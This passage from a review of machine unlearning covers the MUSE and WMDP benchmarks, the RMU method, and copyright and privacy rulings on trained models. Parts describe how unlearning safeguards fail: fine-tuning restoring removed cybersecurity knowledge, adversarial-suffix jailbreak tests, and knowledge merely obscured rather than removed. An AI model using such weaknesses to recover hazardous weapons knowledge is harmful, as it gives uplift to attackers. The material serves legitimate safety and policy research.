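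MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It takes models that had not seen this material, trains them on it, and compares them after unlearning with a baseline trained only on the data to be kept. To measure verbatim memorisation, it gives the model the opening of a passage and uses ROUGE to compare the continuation with the original. To measure knowledge memorisation, it uses ROUGE to compare the model's answers with reference answers. Its privacy leakage score compares how well a membership inference attack works on the unlearned model and on the baseline, with zero meaning no difference. A negative score means that the text still looks like training data, and a positive score means that it looks less like training data than text the model has never seen.

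The results for the Harry Potter books include these:

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Usefulness on data to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retraining baseline | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Reverse training | 0 | 0 | −25.0 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with a penalty for changing answers on the data to be kept | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
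| Method from *Who's Harry Potter?* | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Negative preference optimisation treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model to avoid them. Its verbatim score of 17.0 is much closer to the baseline's 14.3 than reverse training's score of zero. Lee and colleagues state that an unlearned model should ideally behave like the retrained one. On the two memorisation criteria, however, they count lower scores as better and write that methods that often score below the baseline perform "exceptionally well". The method from *Who's Harry Potter?* nearly stops the model from reciting the books but barely affects its answers about them, which agrees with the trivia results of Lynch and colleagues.

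Pushing the overlap too low can also reveal what a company has deleted. On the news articles, a method that combined reverse training with ordinary training on the data to be kept reduced verbatim memorisation to 4.9, against 20.8 for the baseline. Its privacy leakage was 108.1, so an outsider could tell that the model had once been trained on the articles because it was unusually unlikely to produce them. This would be a serious failure for a patient whose medical record was in the data, but a publisher suing the company may find the evidence useful, because it has to show that the company had access to its work.

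The knowledge criterion doesn't fit copyright well either. One MUSE question asks which position the politician Stuart McDonald has been appointed to. The answer, treasurer of the Scottish National Party, is a fact from a news article. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so unlearning the answer removes information the publisher never owned.

Results on the company's criteria were also poor. Models became less useful as the news forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and also as Lee and colleagues made four requests in a row. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), due to appear at a conference in February 2027, found that the preliminary training in TOFU and MUSE makes models substantially worse at following instructions even before unlearning begins. Later audits have found further problems with these benchmarks.

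### What a court would ask

To win an infringement case in the United States, a copyright owner generally has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the alleged copy is substantially similar to the work's original elements. Judges and juries apply this standard case by case. Bogen and colleagues point out that copying a feature such as a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not another. A technique that stops a model from imitating one picture of Mickey Mouse may fail with another.

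ROUGE can't replace this judgement. Two reports of the same event may share many words because they contain the same facts and stock phrases. A retelling of a novel can score low because its wording is new, yet a court might find it too close to the original because it borrows the characters and scenes.

Even a substantially similar output may be lawful as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, whether it transforms the original and how it affects the original's market, so a parody is more likely to qualify than a substitute. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability, but selling the same picture on T-shirts could be infringement. Unlearning changes the model before anyone knows how its output will be used, so if it works, it prevents outputs that might be lawful, such as parodies, as well as those that might infringe.

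Copyright law also recognises a defence called independent creation. In a 1991 case, the US Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems. Neither has copied, so each can hold a copyright. The origin of an output is therefore legally important, and retraining a model seems a good way to determine it.

Training an image generator only on licensed images may not stop it from producing images that infringe copyright. CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. These included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but he appears in photographs that people took themselves and shared, including some from Disney World. When a user asks for "Mickey Mouse", the model draws something that Bogen and colleagues think a court could find substantially similar to the character.

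CommonCanvas is already equivalent to a model retrained without Disney's own pictures, so an unlearning method would have none to remove. Preventing the output would mean deleting photographs that their owners had freely licensed, and perhaps also non-infringing pictures of other cartoon mice.

### A retrained model as evidence

Bogen and colleagues call it "tempting but incorrect" to infer independent creation from a retrained model. In a lawsuit, an AI company could train a new model without the claimant's novel, show that it still produces the disputed passage, and argue that the novel can't have been the cause. But the remaining data may contain other copies of the novel, long quotations or works derived from it, so the passage may still come from the novel indirectly. Proving that no trace is left is extremely difficult in a collection of billions of documents.

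A claimant could argue the opposite, that the passage disappears when the company retrains the model without the book. Bogen and colleagues find this more persuasive but still flawed. Training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently, and even a single model can vary its answers. The passage might have disappeared even if the company had kept the book in the training data.

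In principle, an expert could account for chance as testers do in membership inference, by comparing many models trained with the book to many trained without it. Maini and colleagues note that a 2023 unlearning competition required more than 500 copies of a model for such a test, which they considered too expensive for large language models. The comparison also wouldn't solve the problem of hidden copies of the book, which would affect every model supposedly trained without it.

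Retraining is therefore supporting evidence at best. Bogen and colleagues expect courts may accept suppression if they accept the tests behind it, but warn judges considering unlearning as a remedy about its limits and side effects. Courts have begun to rule on the separate question of whether the weights themselves contain an infringing copy.

### Near access-freeness

Some researchers looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. In February 2023, before the Harry Potter experiment, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a definition based on the two parts of an infringement claim, access and substantial similarity. The paper considered only what a model produces and left open whether training on protected works is lawful.

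For each protected work C, they imagine a safe model, safe_C, trained without access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y that p can produce:

log₂ [ p(y | x) ÷ safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

No output may be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from a model that never had access to the work. It follows that:

probability that p copies C ≤ 2^k × probability that safe_C copies C

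Suppose a safe model would write a particular page of a novel by chance with probability 2^−300. With k = 20, the real model may be about a million times as likely to write it, but the probability is still at most 2^−280. The guarantee is much weaker for short or predictable material. If the safe model would produce a phrase one time in a thousand, k = 10 allows the real model to produce it every time. A looser version of the definition limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over the real model's outputs, instead of the maximum.

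Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such models. They divide the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each part. For any given work, one of the two models has therefore been trained without it. The final system uses both to restrain a third model trained on all the data. In a demonstration, they added repeated copies of two images to a collection of small photographs. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, while each of the other two reproduced only one. SISA, the deletion scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, also divides the training data, but Vyas and colleagues do this to control outputs, and the protected works remain in the training data.

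This method has the same weakness that a retrained model has in court. If copies or close imitations of a work end up in both parts, neither model is safe for that work. CommonCanvas would be a hard case, because Mickey Mouse appears in photographs that nobody would think to label as copies of a Disney drawing.

### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, with k in the role of ε, but Vyas and colleagues explain why the two differ. Revealing a few bits of information about a patient, such as a diagnosis, can violate privacy however the model words it. Copyright protects the wording, and a few bits are too little to infringe. Differential privacy restricts the model itself, while near access-freeness restricts only its outputs, so the weights could contain the entire training set. Near access-freeness also caps how much more likely an output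 can become but sets no minimum, so a model that never quotes the novel can satisfy it. The standard definition of unlearning also sets a minimum, because it requires the model to resemble the retrained one.

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren and colleagues treat differential privacy and near access-freeness as closely related forms of algorithmic stability, which limits how much one training example can affect the result. They argue that this limit restricts too much, because copyright law encourages later authors to use the ideas and facts in earlier works, and sometimes even the protected expression. They argue that it also restricts too little. The Mickey Mouse example suggests one way this can happen, since the character can emerge from many photographs even if no single one has much influence.

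Vyas and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They left fair use out of their definition, which they said made it more conservative, and they said their work could not rule out infringement in every setting. The disagreement is mostly about whether a deliberately strict test is useful to courts or distorts the balance copyright law is meant to strike.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more basic objection to near access-freeness. It proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy a work word for word. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so a user can ask for a book in small pieces. If a safe model would produce the next few words one time in a thousand, k = 10 permits the real model to produce them every time, and the user can repeat this until the book is complete. The definition also gives no guarantee for a single prompt that draws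 on a work's ideas, even though anyone is free to use them.

The paper's alternative takes the user's behaviour into account. It compares the real model with a "clean room", where the user works with a model that has had no access to the protected work. If the user would be unlikely to end up copying the work there, they should also be unlikely to do so with the real model. The paper proves that differential privacy provides this protection if each protected work contributes to at most one item in the training data. A popular character in many people's holiday photographs would break that condition.

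## What regulators and courts have asked of trained models, 2019–2026

In September 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted the right to erasure that unlearning papers usually cite in *Google v CNIL*, a case about search results. The French data-protection regulator had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to apply link-removal requests to every version of its search engine worldwide. The Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, but that within the EU Google had to take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching the links by searching for the person's name.

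The page stays online, and people can still find it by searching for other words. The equivalent for an AI model would be suppression. Compliance is easy to check, because a regulator can search for the name from a computer in Paris. But the ruling is a weak precedent for AI. Search engines link to pages that other people have published, often lawfully, whereas an AI company itself decides to train on someone's data. The Court was also weighing privacy against the public's access to information.

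### Orders to destroy models

In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. The political consultancy had obtained the data by deception.

The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, applied the same remedy to face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, misled them about when the feature was on, and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model developed wholly or partly with biometric data from the app's users, and then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Similar settlements followed with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over a children's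 weight-loss app, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. The aim is to stop the company from benefiting, so it doesn't matter whether the model leaks personal information. Everalbum could have trained a new model on other data. It is much less clear that the company could have kept the old one after approximate unlearning, since the adjusted model would still have been developed partly with the customers' photos.

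A sworn statement is also very different from the evidence that unlearning researchers look for. Thudi and colleagues assumed that a company would forge its training log to avoid deleting anything, while the FTC relies on the threat of prosecution for lying.

In the 2026 law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for some violations and destruction of the whole model for others. This would make the remedy easier to use against an expensive model. They also warn that an incomplete technical fix could replace real accountability.

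### When a model counts as anonymous

In 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it depends on the model, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

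- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions apply to every person whose data the company used. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the available technology and the time and money an attack would require. They may demand tougher tests of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach. The assessment also covers direct access to the model and its accidental disclosure, so a filter on a chatbot isn't enough on its own. Some models fail the conditions by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

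The evidence is mainly the company's own documentation. Regulators can examine how it chose its sources, what it did to keep personal data out of the training set, and how well the model resists known attacks. The Board mentions membership inference as one of the risks. No single item is conclusive, and the Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

A model can meet the retraining baseline and fail the Board's test, or the reverse. A company could perfectly unlearn one woman's phone number, but its model still wouldn't be anonymous if an attacker could extract someone else's. Conversely, a model trained with strong differential privacy might pass the Board's test while her record still slightly influences the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues would not call that unlearning, but the test concerns what people can find out.

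The Board also considered models that a company had built by processing personal data unlawfully. If the company makes the model anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect that operation. The FTC's approach is nearly the opposite, since Everalbum had to destroy its models whether or not they revealed personal data. If the model still holds personal data, EU regulators decide case by case and can, among other things, order the company to erase the model. A company that deploys another company's model must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build it unlawfully.

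Unlearning appears in the opinion only as an optional precaution. A company could let people report that a model had reproduced their data, and then assess whether unlearning techniques would help.

### Do the weights contain copies?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that the lyrics were present in the model, and that storing them as numerical probabilities still counted as reproduction. It held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, did not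 cover this kind of memorisation.

The Munich Regional Court found infringement both in OpenAI's model and in its outputs, according to the law blog TechnoLlama. It barred OpenAI from further infringement, ordered it to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later, but did not prescribe a technical fix. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, yet still made the provider responsible for prevention. The firm suggests filters, licences and retraining for future versions. A filter alone seems unlikely to be enough, because it leaves the copy that the court found in the weights. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher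 Regional Court.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that intangible model weights could be an "article" under the relevant law, but she found that these weights stored none of the photographs. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

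The Munich and Getty rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics when prompted, while Getty, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out, never argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. Getty argued that the model infringed because making it in the UK would have infringed. If that argument is right, testing what the model can reproduce is irrelevant, and unlearning can't help a company, because later changes to the weights don't affect how the company made them.

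Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports on the 2026 hearing before the Court of Appeal. A win for Getty might still have little effect on hosted systems. As Taylor Wessing (2026) explains, a user who downloads Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK, but the web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability would presumably not be importing anything.

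US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A court could therefore order a model destroyed if the model itself counts as an infringing copy. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model has memorised a work if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work can be reconstructed from the model by any means, and that such a model is legally a copy whether or not ordinary users see the text.

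In a later article, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to adopt a more lenient rule and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Under this rule, a company might use unlearning to make an infringing model lawful by making a novel hard to extract, even if the weights still encode it. Under the stricter view, the company would have to show that nobody could reconstruct the novel, which the fine-tuning experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests could be difficult.

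### Settlements and live answers

Some copyright disputes have ended in agreements about files or filters. In a US case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing song lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate if the publishers reported that they were failing. These safeguards only suppress the model's output, and the publishers can test them by prompting the model.

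Anthropic's much larger settlement with book authors did not require the company to change its models. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had stored more than seven million pirated books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Deleting files is easy to define and verify, but it does not change models the company has already trained.

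In *Like Company v Google*, the first generative-AI case to reach the CJEU, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles in answers. The case is mostly about text that need not be in the model's weights, because Gemini can look up web pages while it writes, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the chatbot fetches an article when a user asks about it, making the model unlearn that article would not stop the chatbot from using it.

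Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, delivered his opinion in November 2026. He thought the publisher's questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still gave the provisional view that EU law generally permits training under the data-mining exception. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, a limit that recalls Anthropic's case.

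In assessing the chatbot's answers, Szpunar distinguished facts from the particular way a publication expresses them. One sign of infringement is an answer that reuses that expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a provider is liable if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. The requirement to take adequate measures is a standard of effort, which good filters could meet. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

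### Dangerous capabilities under the AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and mitigate the risks, test the models by attacking them, document the results and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't mention unlearning.

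A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must address four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and releasing it in stages. The examples don't include unlearning, but they aren't exhaustive, so a company could still use it.

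Safeguards must also be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, both against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and against fine-tuning attacks. This matters most for open-weight models. A company decides what level of risk is acceptable, explains why, and uses evaluations to show that the model stays within it. A model's answers to questions about hazardous biology could contribute to that evidence. Comparing the model with one retrained without certain virology papers would not show whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

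Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, identify six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the EU AI Act, including reducing bias, repairing sabotaged models and limiting dangerous outputs. They count only methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes filters. They also note that the measure of success depends on the purpose. A company that unlearns mislabelled examples to make a medical system more accurate should measure accuracy. It doesn't need a privacy guarantee, and it may not have to find every mislabelled example. They think unlearning cannot fix a breach of the Act's rules on the quality of training data for high-risk systems, because those rules apply to the dataset.

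The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights-holders' opt-outs from data mining. The code adds appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs.

### What unlearning papers take the law to require

A court could still read Article 17 as unlearning papers commonly do, with retraining as the standard, but the main legal instruments so far use other tests:

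| Instrument | What it asks for | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v CNIL* | Suppression of links within the EU | Searches for the person's name |
| FTC orders | Destruction of data and of models built with it | A sworn statement or similar confirmation |
| EDPB opinion | An insignificant chance of obtaining anyone's personal data, if the company claims the model is anonymous | Documentation and resistance to attack |
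| *GEMA v OpenAI*, under appeal | An end to copying in the model and its outputs, by means the provider chooses | At least, simple requests that no longer produce the lyrics |
| *Getty v Stability AI*, under appeal | No change to the model | None, since the judge found no copy in the weights |
| Szpunar's opinion, not binding | Reasonable effort to prevent infringing answers | Credible and effective safeguards |
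| AI Act and code of practice | Reduction of systemic risk to an acceptable level | Evaluations and adversarial tests |

A method can score well in a paper without answering the legal question. A high forget quality on TOFU, for example, covers only a few invented authors, while a regulator applying the EDPB's test would consider everyone in the training data. The FTC would ask whether the company built the model with data it should not have used. In some places the law is less demanding than the papers, particularly where it accepts suppression.

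Companies have mostly chosen suppression over unlearning. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought technical experts together with data-protection regulators from around the world. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts agreed developers did not routinely use exact or approximate unlearning and that most relied on filters. Some experts thought even saving deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining was impractical, because companies may update an old model instead of training a new one from scratch.

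The experts did not dismiss removal. One noted that users can get around filters and argued that the information a model stores matters even if the model rarely outputs it. The group also heard that suppression can't replace removal where a model's training data matters legally. Bogen and colleagues give the example of child sexual abuse material, where removal may be necessary but isn't enough, since a model can generate new images by combining other things it has learned. For privacy, Hutson and colleagues suggest exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, where the company may later need a record for an audit, and filters for everyday use.

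## Unlearning as removal of dangerous knowledge, 2024

Catastrophic-risk researchers took up unlearning partly because they expected new government standards, although nobody had a legal right to make an AI company delete virology from its models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that called for studying whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Soon afterwards, researchers asked for $280,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. According to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, they planned to write tests of hazardous knowledge, develop unlearning methods to remove it, and send the results to NIST, the US standards agency. They received $190,000, all that remained in the fund. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, backed the grant and advised the project.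 He argued that the order gave such research a much better chance of shaping regulation.

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, which presented a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and a new unlearning method. They noted that most earlier methods erased particular records or facts. Eldan and Russinovich had tried to erase a whole fictional world, but nobody had shown that unlearning could remove a field of science from a model.

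### Questions close to the danger

WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The Center for AI Safety's online announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a consortium of over twenty universities, consultants and companies, and gives a total of 4,157 questions, a number the researchers later reduced.

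The questions are based on a threat model for each field, which sets out what an attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from choosing a pathogen, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of its computers after a break-in. Of the cybersecurity questions, 1,242 cover finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack. The chemistry questions cover obtaining ingredients and making, purifying, transporting and using a substance.

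A public test made of real weapons instructions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues built WMDP from proxies. They sorted knowledge into three levels, ranging from harmless general biology to a recipe for smallpox. WMDP draws on the middle level, which includes expert virology and reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses. The researchers hoped that a model without this knowledge could not supply the most dangerous kind.

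Some questions cover precursors of hazardous knowledge, and others cover its components or closely related topics. A cyberweapon, for example, combines a harmful payload with a trigger and a way to infect computers, so the test can include separate questions on each part. The test focuses on knowledge useful for attack, because unlearning biosafety procedures would harm the people who rely on them.

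The team then dropped any question that experts flagged as too sensitive. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Lawyers also helped check the test against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether the proxies worked. The one model they tested scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the use of proxies, but both sets of questions came from the same project and the same threat models. The comparison can't show whether the model would fail at a task unlike an exam question.

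### How RMU works

The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model represents each token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. When the text is hazardous, RMU pushes the activations in a fairly early layer towards large, meaningless values that are hard for later layers to use. Reverse training and the Harry Potter method instead change a model by correcting its predictions of the next token.

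1. The researchers collect a forget set. For biology, they used the scientific papers from which experts had written the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for relevant passages and had a language model rate them from 0 to 10, keeping those that scored at least 9.
2. They choose ordinary text whose treatment by the model should not change. They used Wikipedia articles, which worked better than general texts on biology and computing.
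3. They pick a random direction for the activations and keep it fixed throughout training.
4. They feed the model hazardous and ordinary text, alternating between biology and cybersecurity, and calculate a loss, a number that training tries to reduce.
5. They adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, for a few hundred rounds at most.

The loss has two parts:

L_forget = average over hazardous texts of (1/n_f) × Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

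L_retain = average over ordinary texts of (1/n_r) × Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

- t is a token, and Σₜ adds up the results for all tokens in a text.
- n_f and n_r are the numbers of tokens in a hazardous text and an ordinary text.
- M_updated(t) is the list of activations for that token, at the chosen layer, in the model under treatment.
- M_frozen(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
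- u is the random direction, a list of numbers scaled to length 1.
- c sets how far along that direction the activations should go.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- α sets how much the method penalises changes on ordinary text.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so that the target is (3, 4). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) has a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 from the target, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards it. If an ordinary token's activations move from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α = 1,200, the value used for the smallest model, adds 12 to the loss. The method can therefore change activations a lot on hazardous text but very little on ordinary text.

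The first version, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the effect came from making the activations larger, whatever the direction. They replaced the direction with a random one and got the same performance. The resulting method, RMU, therefore only has to disrupt the model's processing of text on the subject, without finding where the model stores a fact.

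### Scores before and after

The researchers treated three open-weight models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

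Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject should score about 25% by guessing, which is the target. A score well below that would be suspicious, because a model that reliably avoids the right answers can probably recognise them.

If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough calculation, Zephyr could answer about 52% of the biology questions before RMU and 8% afterwards. Guessing on all 1,273 questions would rarely score above 28%, so all three models still did better than chance in biology. Clues in the wording of the options may explain some of the margin above chance.

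Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, reduced the model's score only to 43.8%, and the model's rating on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.43. With RMU, the rating was still 7.10. SCRUB's developers had designed it for image classifiers, and other researchers had found that it works badly without most of the relevant training examples, which nobody can list in full for a subject like virology. Li and colleagues suggested that this need for examples was one reason SCRUB failed.

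The overall drop in MMLU was small, but scores in related subjects fell much further. Yi's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Its college biology score fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU had removed too much, including introductory virology. Related subjects could also be affected when they used RMU on topics unrelated to weapons. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%.

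The researchers did not try to remove dangerous chemical knowledge. TIME reported that they thought it was more closely intertwined with general knowledge and could enable less harm. The chemistry questions therefore only measure what a model knows.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still there but hidden. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the models' internal states, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This was a stronger result than Lynch and colleagues had found for the Harry Potter model, whose internal state still revealed answers to easy trivia questions.

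In another test, an automated attack added nonsense text to a question and kept changing that text to make the model answer. The original Yi model answered in under 50 steps, but the treated model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The test used only one question in each field, so it provides little evidence of how the treated model would hold up against a wider range of attacks.

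### How the meaning changed

In privacy research, the forget set consists of records from the training data. Li and colleagues instead collected papers and code that represented a subject. Their method didn't require knowing whether those papers had been in the training data of the three models, which other organisations had built. They wanted the unlearning to spread from this sample to the rest of the field, which would be a fault in a privacy case.

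The WMDP Benchmark kept its questions out of the unlearning process to test whether forgetting spreads beyond the forget set. The separation was only partial in biology, where the forget set included the papers the questions were based on. TOFU, by contrast, tests models on the same questions and answers they were trained to forget.

They also had no retrained model for comparison, and judged success against the chance level on WMDP and the original model's scores on other tests. Retraining without the forget set would not have solved the problem they cared about. A commenter on the online essay *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* pointed out that if hazardous knowledge came from identifiable examples, a developer could leave them out before training. The commenter thought most unlearning research did not address the harder case, in which a model assembles the knowledge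 from many harmless texts.

The treated model's gibberish would also count against it under the privacy standard, because observers could infer from it what the developer removed, as they could from very low overlap scores in MUSE. A biosecurity agency, however, has little reason to hide that a model has unlearned virology.

The adversary is now a person who wants help with a weapon. Li and colleagues assumed this person could prompt a company's model, or fine-tune it through the company's service, but could not download the weights. They excluded downloads because further training on the forget set brought the cybersecurity knowledge back. A company that keeps the weights can respond to such training. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* suggests applying unlearning again after customers fine-tune a model, to remove any hazardous knowledge it has regained.

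The older definition remained in use alongside the new one. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (May 2024), Liu described the goal as a model equivalent to a retrained one, or at least one that behaves like it, but listed dangerous capabilities among the things people wanted to remove. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) separated "data removal" from "capability control". They considered privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the targets are specific data points.

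### What a low score says about practical help

Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score might still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge after unlearning. A model that never learned virology would score about 25%, but so would one that had learned it and could no longer use it. RMU changes only three layers, and the researchers conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". If so, RMU suppresses knowledge, even though it changes the weights.

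A multiple-choice test also measures only part of what an attacker needs. One sample question is about which mutation often appears in a particular part of the poliovirus genome when scientists grow the virus in cell culture. A model might answer correctly because it has memorised a sentence from a paper, without understanding the biology. Li and colleagues raised this problem, and added that their questions can't measure whether a model would give someone useful information at the right moment in planning or carrying out an attack.

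Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and critics could argue that these are the real obstacles. Li and colleagues replied that automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles. They also included questions on troubleshooting experiments, a skill people often learn through practice. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't establish how much less help an attacker would get from a model that scores 31% instead of 64%.

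An uplift study could measure this more directly by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model. WMDP is much cheaper and runs automatically. Li and colleagues suggested treating a high score as a reason to examine the model more closely, including by having biosecurity experts try to get harmful help from it. They warned that, after unlearning, relying on WMDP alone could make a model seem safer than it is.

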